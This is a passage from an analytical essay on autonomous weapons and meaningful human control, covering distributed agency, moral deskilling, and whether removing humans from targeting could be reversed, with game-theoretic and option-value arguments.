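This history is a good reason to ask whose control people want to preserve. A villager under attack controls neither a piloted bomber nor an autonomous drone, but a pilot's judgement can save the villager if the pilot recognises a funeral and turns back. A theory that no longer gives priority to human purposes would also have to explain why killing the villager is wrong. Biswas Mellamphy writes about AI in general and recommends speculation, not policy, so it would be unfair to call her an advocate of unsupervised weapons.

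In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Elke Schwarz mentions writers who would accept weaker human moral agency and rely on machines to act morally instead, in the hope of a better society. They admit that people would lose something but expect them to gain more. Their argument therefore depends on how well the machines would behave, and the history of tools does little to support it.

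### Rules for the whole system

A more common conclusion is that rules should cover the people, data and machines together rather than focus on the final operator. Bode (2025) bases advice for armed forces on this conclusion in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*.

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations, objects to how the American and British armed forces describe working with AI. They treat it as a tool and want to give people and machines the tasks that each does best, a division that engineers call a MABA–MABA list, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". Bode argues that handing over a task also changes the work that remains. Someone who used to search for targets may now only monitor software, which can cause the lapses of attention that Hawley described. She concludes that agency in targeting is distributed, because it arises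 from the interaction between people and machines and belongs wholly to neither.

She pictures distributed agency as a line with human agency at one end and machine agency at the other. In her view, armed forces should work out where each of their practices falls on that line, decide which are unacceptable, and write guidelines accordingly. For example, she suggests that strong software influence may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets.

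These two tasks are hard to separate. As Davidovic argued about AI agents, whoever combines the reports largely determines which targets an army hits. The line is also misleading if it implies that people lose whatever machines gain. An analyst whose software finds every earlier photograph of a building may have more agency than before, even though the software does most of the work. Bode herself says that agency lies in the relations between people and machines, which a position on a single line can't fully describe.

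In *“Meaningful Human Control” and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, Hälterlein and Weber analyse a screenshot of the "Ethical AI Demonstrator" for the Future Combat Air System, a multinational European project for highly automated air combat. The demonstrator is supposed to show how people could remain responsible. They find that the weapon becomes less effective as people take more responsibility, that users cannot trace how the system reached its results, and that users are likely to favour its recommendations. In their view, neither clear responsibility nor effective control is feasible unless armed forces give up some of the speed they gain from automation. One screenshot of a demonstration is weak evidence about a finished system, but the conclusion is useful because it identifies speed as something armed forces would have to sacrifice.

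The strike on the school in Minab supports looking beyond the operator, because the mistake was in a database long before anyone approved the target. Amoore's work suggests other places to look. When police use facial recognition at a protest, the software may produce a score such as 0.67, and somebody must have decided how high the score has to be before a person becomes a target of interest. Amoore thinks examining such choices should create more points at which people can be responsible.

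It is less clear where the system ends. Suchman also wants citizens and international institutions to control the decision to go to war. That may be right, but no one can use it to decide which parts of a weapon to inspect. Aurel Sari already feared that the definition agreed in Geneva was too loose for states to know which equipment needs a legal review. The problem would be much worse if the system included every analyst and database. Johns adds that reformers who seek new international rules may overlook the existing law, including commercial law and the NATO treaty, that supports makers of military technology.

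Nobody can order an arrangement of people and machines to be careful, so lawmakers would also have to divide the proposal into duties for particular people or organizations. For example, they could require the agency that keeps a target database to record when it last checked each entry, the engineers who change the software to tell its users what has changed, and the commander to sign off on the score at which a name is added to the target list. Each of these duties falls on people who can influence an attack long before the final approval.

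### How software could wear judgement down

Schwarz starts from the same view of technology but focuses more on its effects on the person. She rejects the idea that weapons are neutral tools. In her view, technology helps shape what people notice, what they aim for and how they reason about right and wrong. Some systems can therefore weaken the abilities people need to make moral decisions.

Schwarz describes three ways this happens. People tend to defer to computers, especially under pressure. They often can't tell what the software takes into account, because it leaves out anything nobody has turned into data. And a system that recommends an attack within seconds creates a sense of urgency, but moral deliberation takes time. Schwarz adopts the theory of responsibility behind the tracking and tracing conditions, and concludes that all three effects make the theory's requirements harder to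 meet.

Practice may not solve these problems. An operator can correct a machine only if its display matches a pattern the operator remembers, and these patterns take time to learn. AI systems need frequent updates, so the software may change before the operator has learned how it behaves. Schwarz also draws on Suchman's earlier research on how people interpret computers. We can't read each other's minds, so we infer other people's intentions from what they do. We do the same with computers and credit them with reasons they may not have.

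Schwarz argues that a commander's mind is less opaque to soldiers than a computer is, because they usually know something about their commander's training, preferences and prejudices. If a commander gave an order that unfairly endangered people with darker skin, the operator might recognise the prejudice and challenge the order, but might never notice the same bias in software that had acquired it from training data.

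This is plausible for an officer the operator knows well, but many soldiers never meet the people who choose their targets. Testers can also run software on thousands of images and measure how often it makes mistakes with different groups, which they could hardly do with a commander. So an army may find it easier to detect bias in software than in its officers, even if the individual operator finds it harder. The test results help the operator only if someone passes them on.

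Schwarz also warns that armed forces may lose moral skills if they rely on software for difficult choices. She calls the result a "de-skilled moral agent" in the subtitle of *Silicon Valley Goes to War*. In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), she suggests that the decline of ethics in war may foreshadow a similar decline in public life.

There is only indirect evidence that officers who spend years approving software recommendations become worse at moral judgement. Hawley reported that operators of automated equipment lose technical skills they rarely use, and experiments have shown people abandoning a correct answer when a machine gives a different one. Researchers could test for moral de-skilling by giving the same difficult cases, without any software, to officers who have done this work and to similar officers who have not. Until someone does, it is a reasonable worry based on an analogy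 with pilots who lose their flying skills.

### What the history of tools can't prove

Even if people have always acted through tools, it doesn't follow that no tool can take away their agency, or that nothing is lost when they leave the targeting loop. An event can involve a tool without being an exercise of anyone's agency. Suppose a landmine kills a farmer 30 years after a war. People made the mine and laid it, but nobody judged that this farmer should die, and the soldier who buried it may have died by then.

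The strong form of the more-than-human view implies that human agency is more vulnerable. Someone who alters Otto's notebook damages his property and misleads him, but if the notebook is part of his mind, they also alter his mind. Anyone who believes that tools are part of human judgement should therefore expect bad tools to damage it. Schwarz's conclusion fits this view better than the claim that nothing is lost does.

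A more careful defender could say that tools move agency from one person to another and never destroy it. When the operator stops choosing targets, the programmer and the commander choose them earlier. Wood's commander, who set tight limits on an anti-tank weapon before launch, gives this argument some support. But people who decide earlier know less about the particular attack, and they may have judged only a type of target. How much agency survives depends on the tool.

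The opposite argument, that a weapon deprives its users of agency simply because tools shape how people think, is no better. Rifles also shape how soldiers think, but soldiers who use them still have agency.

### Four tools compared

Someone who acts for reasons they understand should know their tool well enough to tell what it will do or what its output means. If the tool is wrong, they should be able to find evidence of the error and stop the attack because of it.

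*Decentering Anthropos*, a student essay by Knight (2023), summarises research on how the infantry rifle shapes soldiers and their idea of acceptable killing. Recruits learn to see themselves through their weapon. The US Marines' Rifleman's Creed includes the words "My rifle, without me, is useless. Without my rifle, I am useless." Even if this is true, a soldier who sees a man holding up his trousers can still lower the rifle. A tool can deeply influence a person and still leave a particular decision to them. A rifle also gives no advice, so the soldier can doubt only the order and what they see.

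An artillery firing table lists how high to raise the barrel for each distance, given the gun, the shell and the propellant charge, with corrections for wind and temperature. Most gunners could not calculate these figures themselves, but they know what the figures mean. If an observer reports that the shells are landing 200 metres short, the crew can correct the aim. Users can therefore understand a tool well enough to use it without knowing how its makers produced the answers. The table does not show who is at the point of impact, so people still have to determine that.

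ATLAS, a US Army target-ranking programme that Schwarz describes, aimed to let the crews of ground vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than by hand. The system gives the crew a list of "objects of interest" and leaves them to determine whether each is hostile. An Army engineer compared it to an extra soldier in the tank. The comparison is fair if the crew can look at each object themselves. It is much less fair for a list of names like Lavender's, where an officer sees a score based on messages and movements that they have no time to examine. The officer can refuse a name but may have no grounds for doing so and, like Davidovic's prosecutor, can't take account of evidence they never receive.

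The commander understands the limits of the radar munition, which searches for targets on its own. Before launch, she can use test results or new intelligence to dispute its suitability, and she can decide not to use it. She can therefore refuse a type of target in a certain area, but not the individual radar that the munition finds.

| Tool | Can the user understand it? | Can the user dispute it? | Can the user refuse? |
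|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Yes | It gives no advice, but the soldier can question the order | Until the shot |
| Artillery table | Yes, though usually not how the figures were calculated | Yes, by checking where the shells land | Until each shot |
| Target-ranking system | Often only in part, because the basis of a score may be hidden | Only with other evidence and time to use it | Formally for every target, but often without grounds |
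| Munition that searches alone | Its target type and limits, but not which target it will find | Before launch only | Before launch only |

A more autonomous weapon does not always leave its user with less agency. An officer who uses a system that ranks targets can refuse a strike until the last moment, but may have no reason to doubt a wrong target. A commander who launches a well-understood munition that searches for its own target can't act on anything she learns after launch, though she may have excellent reasons for launching it. Which of them has lost more agency depends on how much the officer can check and how long the munition searches.

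The answers also depend on how the army treats refusals. A soldier who refuses to fire may face punishment, and an officer who has to explain every refusal but no approvals will probably refuse less often. Suchman and Weber are right that we cannot learn this by examining the weapon alone.

### Does automatic trust help?

Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto's notebook was part of his mind partly because he trusted it automatically. An officer who works all day with a targeting system and never questions it trusts it in the same way, which seems to be a reason to regard the system's output as the officer's own belief. But researchers who study human supervision consider such trust a danger, which they call automation bias. If we took the argument at face value, officers would have a stronger claim to be making their own decisions the more prone they were to this bias.

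We can resolve this by distinguishing between believing something and judging whether it is true. Inga walks to the museum without checking her memory, so she believes the address without having examined the evidence for it. Similarly, automatic trust may show that the officer believes a man is a fighter, but not that the officer has considered whether the man is one. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target requires more than belief.

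Past endorsement, another of those features, causes a further problem. Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself. Those in a targeting system come from analysts, other databases and a model's calculations, and the officer has never seen most of them before. If past endorsement is necessary, the system is not part of the officer's mind but more like a colleague whose reports the officer should be ready to question. If it is unnecessary, as Clark and Chalmers think possible, other people can change the officer's beliefs by updating the software. Neither answer makes an unexamined approval a better exercise of agency.

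Trust is sometimes reasonable, however. Gunners in a battle also sensibly accept the figures in a firing table without recalculating them, and they can correct their trust because they soon see when shells land in the wrong place. An officer who approves targets from a list of names may never find out whether the person killed was a fighter. Trust therefore counts in favour of a targeting system if it rests on good results in similar conditions and users would lose it when the system starts to fail, but counts against the system if they would keep trusting it regardless.

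### Someone who can answer

Distributed agency is an awkward idea for courts. Bode acknowledges that international law is built around human accountability and needs people to whom it can address its demands. Bode and Huelss expect decisive parts of the agency in autonomous weapons to be inaccessible to human reasoning, which would make these people harder to find. In *On Intuition*, a lecture summary, Amoore observes that legal cases keep looking for a particular surgeon, drone pilot or analyst who made the error, although a combination of human and algorithm made the decision. She proposes replacing this search with a more distributed ethics.

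Defenders of the individual decision-maker have a good reply in the Nuremberg tribunal's 1946 judgment, which held that people, not abstract entities, commit international crimes, and that the law can be enforced only by punishing the individuals responsible. The defendants wanted to hide behind the state. People could hide behind a combination of officers, databases and algorithms in the same way, since each person involved could truthfully say that the decision was not theirs alone. Relatives of the dead would then receive a description of the network, but no one would explain to them why the attack happened.

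This defence doesn't assume that individuals are self-contained. Courts already convict people who acted with others, under orders and with equipment they could not have built. They ask what a particular person knew and could have done. If the operator could have done very little, singling out the operator creates the moral crumple zone that Bode also warns about. An inquiry should therefore follow the decision through the whole system, as Suchman and Amoore recommend, and then name the people who could have understood the danger and prevented it.

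Suchman's best example supports the importance of individual judgment more than she says. In early 2003, a senior official at the US National Security Agency asked Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, to help monitor United Nations delegates to gain an advantage in winning support for the invasion of Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, leaked the memo to the press. The British government prosecuted her but dropped the case in 2004, after her lawyer threatened to use the trial to examine the legal basis of the war. Suchman tells the story to argue for democratic control over the decision to fight, and Gun's refusal did not stop the invasion. But Gun could refuse only because the request reached a person who could understand its purpose and decide it was wrong. If software had carried out the request automatically, nobody at GCHQ would have had the chance to refuse.

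## Would taking humans out of targeting be irreversible?

If an army regretted taking people out of targeting and its drones still had radio links, an engineer could make the drones wait for human approval by changing a setting. But the officers giving approval might no longer know how to judge a target, and the army might lose battles because approval took extra minutes and its enemy had not made the same change. By then the army might also have trained, equipped and promoted its people on the assumption that software chooses targets, and the public might have stopped expecting anything else. Some of these obstacles would be much harder to overcome than others.

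### Skill and moral practice

The loss of moral skills that Schwarz fears in officers who rely on software is called *moral deskilling*. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Vallor (2013) explains how automation could cause it. She follows Aristotle, who held that people acquire virtues in much the same way as skills. People learn honesty by repeatedly telling the truth, at first by imitating an honest person, until they know whom to tell, when and how. On this view, soldiers learn restraint by repeatedly deciding when to use force. If software makes these decisions, soldiers lose that practice, and they can't learn by imitating the software because it works too differently from a person.

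Keeping a human supervisor would not solve the problem. Vallor argues that people are qualified to overrule a decision only if they have made many similar decisions themselves and learned from their mistakes. The first officers to supervise autonomous weapons would have this experience from earlier postings, but their successors would only ever have approved or vetoed what software proposed. An army might not notice the loss of this experience until the first group had retired.

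Vallor presents this as a risk, not as something researchers have observed in armies. She notes that computers have given many workers more demanding jobs, and that an army can deskill its soldiers without machines by making them follow templates and decision trees. Güneysu (2026) is more certain, calling moral deskilling a "tangible threat" in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* questions whether deskilling is the right concept for studying these weapons.

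Practice at killing may also harm soldiers. *A Taste of Armageddon* considers whether autonomous weapons could spare them moral injury, a lasting psychological harm that can follow from killing. The paper treats moral injury as a deterioration of character. If killing damages some soldiers' character, more practice at it won't reliably improve their judgement.

The best evidence on deskilling comes from other automated work, especially flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in aircraft with a navigation computer. They could still read the instruments and steer by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. But when they had to navigate without the computer, only one completed the arrival, approach and abandoned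 landing without a significant error. Three descended below the permitted height, and six flew the wrong heading after giving up the landing.

Casner and colleagues also made the pilot's altimeter show a false height and switched off the automatic warning. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five never compared the reading with the cockpit's other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they sometimes practised for puzzling readings did no better than the rest, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

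The weaker skills were those most like an officer's judgement of a target, such as keeping track of a changing situation and working out why two pieces of evidence disagree. However, the experiment can't show how much skill the pilots had lost to automation, because it had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group of pilots who had always navigated by hand. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often also made more navigation errors, so people may keep more of their skill if they closely follow what the machine is doing, though that is hard to do for years with a machine that rarely fails.

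Studies of doctors disagree about whether using AI erodes skill. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports on 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas 28.4 per cent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 per cent a few months afterwards. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at a single centre, found no such decline, and the doctors who had been best at the start kept their higher detection rate. Neither result shows what happens to judgements about killing, but together they suggest that deskilling depends on how people use a system and is not inevitable.

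Reversibility depends on whether people can recover a lost skill. The US Naval Academy cut its course in navigating by the stars in 1998, because satellite navigation had made it seem outdated, and later stopped teaching the subject altogether. The Navy restored the subject in 2015, when it had begun to worry about cyberattacks. According to Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015), the new instruction lasted three hours, too little to make anyone skilled with a sextant. Retired navigators had founded an association to preserve the skill, but it had disbanded in 2002 as its members died. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, however, and one of its instructors shared his materials. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) adds that nearly 600 students a year also gain some practical exposure on summer cruises.

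Restoring moral judgement could be harder. A navigator can check a star sighting against a satellite position and see the error, but an officer often never learns whether a target was wrong. Vallor doubts that war games and virtual reality have enough "moral gravity" to replace real decisions, and she thinks textbooks certainly can't. She may be too pessimistic. Many armies have gone decades without fighting and still produced officers who take the law of war seriously, so exercises and peacetime discipline must teach something. Those armies did have veterans or allies to learn from, as the Navy had the Merchant Marine Academy.

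Aviation authorities have tried to keep pilots from losing manual skills, instead of restoring those skills afterward. Investigators of the Air France Flight 447 crash listed the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among its causes, and industry guidance now recommends regular manual practice, according to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*. Vallor proposes something similar for armed forces: automate only the tasks in which people consistently make intolerable mistakes, and leave the other decisions to soldiers. An army that did this could probably rebuild its skills in the automated tasks within a few years. If every unit had automated its targeting a generation earlier, there might be nobody left who could teach it.

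### When the enemy is faster

An army can also come to depend on autonomy because its enemy has it. Imagine two armies that hunt each other's mobile rocket launchers with drones. A launcher fires and drives away two minutes later. A drone overhead can strike in 90 seconds if its software selects the target, but needs four minutes if an officer has to approve. While both armies require approval, most launchers escape. If one army drops the requirement, it starts destroying the other's launchers, and the other soon drops it too.

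Suppose each army values the outcome at 4 if only its enemy requires human approval, 3 if both do, 2 if neither does, and 1 if only it does. Whatever the enemy does, each army is better off without the requirement, because 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1. Both end up with 2, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Restoring approval would take only an afternoon, but an army that did so alone would drop from 2 to 1.

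The two armies could agree to restore human approval together, but each would have to trust the other. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite photographs, but they can't see whether a drone's software waits for a person's approval. An army could remove that step overnight, and the other might not find out until it began losing launchers.

The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare* reports that the United States declined to support a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons because it wanted to keep its technological lead over China and Russia. Critics quoted there regard the American requirement for senior officials to approve these weapons as a temporary safeguard that fast machine warfare could eliminate. This is evidence of what governments fear, but it doesn't show how much human approval would slow them down.

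The example also depends on launchers moving within two minutes. If they stayed for 20, requiring approval would be only a slight disadvantage, and against a bridge or a fuel depot it would hardly matter. Armed forces have sometimes restored human control during a war, as Britain did with its Brimstone missile and the US Air Force with the Patriot. The order that stopped the Patriots from firing was acceptable only because the missile threat had passed. Competitive dependence therefore seems reversible when the threat fades or when speed matters little. It is least reversible in a war between armies with similar technology, particularly if jamming also blocks a drone's requests for approval.

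### Organisations and equipment

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the American military's scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the schedule in a memo of 30 November. Under the memo, the project's staff were to direct the armed services on careers in robotics by 4 December, consult Congress by the end of the year and nominate a commander by 7 January. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Each service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (Xinhua, 2026), citing The Wall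 Street Journal, puts the Pentagon's budget request for drones and defences against them at $74 billion.

Nothing Vincent reports from the memo would remove people from targeting, despite what the command's name suggests. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers, and an unmanned system may have a pilot on the ground who chooses every target.

The command could still make it harder to change course later. Officers' careers will depend on it, and companies will have contracts to protect. If they come to see human approval as an obstacle to what they do well, a defense secretary who wanted to require more of it would have to overcome their resistance. But a single commander could also impose an approval rule on all the services at once, which is difficult while each runs its own programmes.

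Organisations can also be closed. The Pentagon closed its Joint Forces Command in 2011, though it moved many of the functions elsewhere. How hard the change would be to reverse depends largely on Congress, which has to authorise a new command of this type. Without new legislation, according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". A successor could withdraw those delegated powers, but a command with its own statute and budget would be harder to dissolve.

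Equipment can be harder to change than organisations. Some of Russia's drones in Ukraine have no antenna for remote control, so headquarters cannot make them wait for human approval. An army that wanted to restore approval would have to refit or replace all its drones of this kind. If an army instead fits radio links it does not currently plan to use, it pays more for each drone but can restore approval later.

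### What people come to accept

Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that norms about weapons come from what armed forces do as well as from what diplomats agree. Their main example is air defence, where crews have for decades operated guns and missiles that leave them only seconds to intervene. No conference decided that this was enough human control. This very small human role became normal as armed forces designed, trained with and used the systems, before governments began to discuss autonomous weapons.

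The Geneva talks partly support this argument. Singapore cited air defence, an existing practice, when it objected to a requirement of lasting human control. But the practice may be justified, because a missile approaching a warship has nobody on board and the crew could die if the defence were slower. The norm has become worse only if governments later accept the same few seconds for decisions to attack people in a town.

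Humans could be taken out of targeting without anyone deciding on it. Suppose a unit gives its officers ten minutes to examine each target and halves the time every year. After four years they have 37.5 seconds. Few commanders would have accepted the whole reduction at once, but each asked only for somewhat faster work than the previous one, and all of them can truthfully say that a person approves every strike.

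Bode proposes tracking how people and machines work together over time to see how human agency changes. An army could do this by recording how long reviews take and how often officers look at the original evidence. People could then notice a decline in human review and object to it. Without such records, new officers would know only the practice in place when they joined.

Norms can also become stricter after a weapon comes into use. The House bill that would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against another source came a few months after the strike on the school in Minab. But a scandal can have this effect only if the public hears about it, and armed forces keep most of the relevant facts secret. ABC News reported in November that Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy groups want governments to act before AI weapons become too common to regulate easily. Activists quoted in the report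 said armed forces have used drones that strike independently in some conflicts, but not yet widely. If so, most of the habits a treaty would have to change have not formed yet.

### Bans on lasers and landmines

Governments have agreed to give up weapons before, though some agreements required them to give up more than others. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers shows that governments can reject a weapon before their forces depend on it, but does not show that they could remove one afterwards. Several countries had worked on blinding lasers, and a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale, but no army had come to rely on them. The ban also covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable an enemy's optical equipment.

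Landmines are a better test, because armies had used them for most of the twentieth century. More than 160 states have joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and they have destroyed over 55 million mines from their stockpiles. Some of these states had planned to defend their borders with mines. Finland joined only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million. So even an old, cheap and useful weapon can disappear from many arsenals. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and mining the border had little military value for many of the states that did.

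In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty. All five border Russia, and they said its invasion of Ukraine had made the region more dangerous. The treaty requires six months' notice, so the withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine also tried to leave, but under the treaty a state can't complete its withdrawal during a war, so it declared that it was suspending its obligations instead. Other members disputed its right to suspend them.

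Restraint is therefore reversible too. The five governments abandoned it because they feared an enemy who had not accepted the same limit, and much the same fear would stop an army from restoring human approval. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably also be weakest along the borders of states that had refused to join.

The withdrawals can also be used to argue for a ban. Finland had to obtain new mines, but it could leave the treaty openly, after a parliamentary debate, and it knew what it was taking back. A government that gave up autonomous weapons and later needed them could do the same, though it would lose some time and money, and perhaps some soldiers. An army whose officers had gradually stopped judging targets would have no formal process for reversing the change and no notice period in which to reconsider it. This is a reason for caution about autonomy, provided that a country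 would have time to rearm before an attack.

### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in 1974 why a decision that can't be undone calls for more caution than one that can. They were writing about developing natural areas, but the reasoning also applies to weapons. Suppose a government can field an autonomous weapon in the first of two periods or wait until the second. The weapon has a 0.6 probability of being good and a 0.4 probability of being bad. Counting both its military value and its effect on civilians, a good weapon is worth +10 in each period and a bad one −10. After the first period the government learns which it is, whether or not it has fielded the weapon.

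Fielding the weapon is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average in the first period. If the government can undo its decision, it will keep a good weapon in the second period and withdraw a bad one, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, for a total of 8. If it can't, the second period is worth 2 again, for a total of 4. If the government waits, it gains nothing in the first period and fields the weapon in the second only if it is good, for a total of 6. It should therefore field the weapon now if it can withdraw it later, and wait if it can't.

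Most real cases lie in between. Fielding the weapon now would be better than waiting only if the government had more than a 50 per cent chance of withdrawing it if it turned out to be bad. If withdrawal were certain to succeed but expensive, it could cost up to 5 before waiting became better. On this reasoning, it is worth paying for a radio link that makes a later change possible and for a unit that keeps judging targets without software.

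Irreversibility doesn't always favour waiting. If the probability that the weapon is good were above two thirds, the government should field it at once, even if it could never take it back, because the benefits lost by waiting through the first period would outweigh the risk. Someone confident that autonomous weapons would save many civilians can therefore accept the calculation and still refuse to wait. Even when the decision can be reversed, withdrawing a bad weapon prevents only later harm and can't bring back the people it has already killed.

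The result changes if the government can learn the truth only by using the weapon, or if an enemy fields one first. In the second case, suppose the government loses 2 in each period it is without the weapon.

| Situation | Field now, can undo | Field now, can't undo | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government learns the truth either way | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| It learns only by using the weapon | 8 | 4 | 2 |
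| An enemy already has the weapon | 7.2 | 4 | 3.2 |

If learning requires use, a government that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. Its best option is then to field the weapon late and gain 2, while fielding all the weapons now would gain 4 even if that can't be undone. But it could do better by fielding only a tenth of them at first. If that were enough to reveal the truth, the plan would be worth 5.8, even if that tenth had to stay in service for good.

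In such a trial, tests and a few months of use could show how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, but not whether officers lose their judgement over 20 years or governments slowly come to accept less control. Those losses would become clear only after long use, when they may already be hard to repair. A trial should therefore include comparable units that keep making the decisions themselves. These units would provide a baseline for measuring any loss, and people who could teach the others if the trial went badly.

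When an enemy fields the weapon first, a government loses more by waiting. With the numbers above, waiting stops being the better choice once the government loses more than about 1.4 per period by being without the weapon. The government may also learn from the enemy's use, since it can study the wreckage and the casualties without fielding anything. But withdrawing a bad weapon becomes harder. If the government lost more than 10 per period by being without the weapon, it would keep even a bad one, although it could physically give it up.

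These drawbacks vary from task to task. An enemy's fast autonomous drones may force an army to automate its defences against them, because an officer's approval would come too late. But the drones give the army much less reason to stop requiring an officer's approval before it bombs a building, since the building will still be there after the officer decides.
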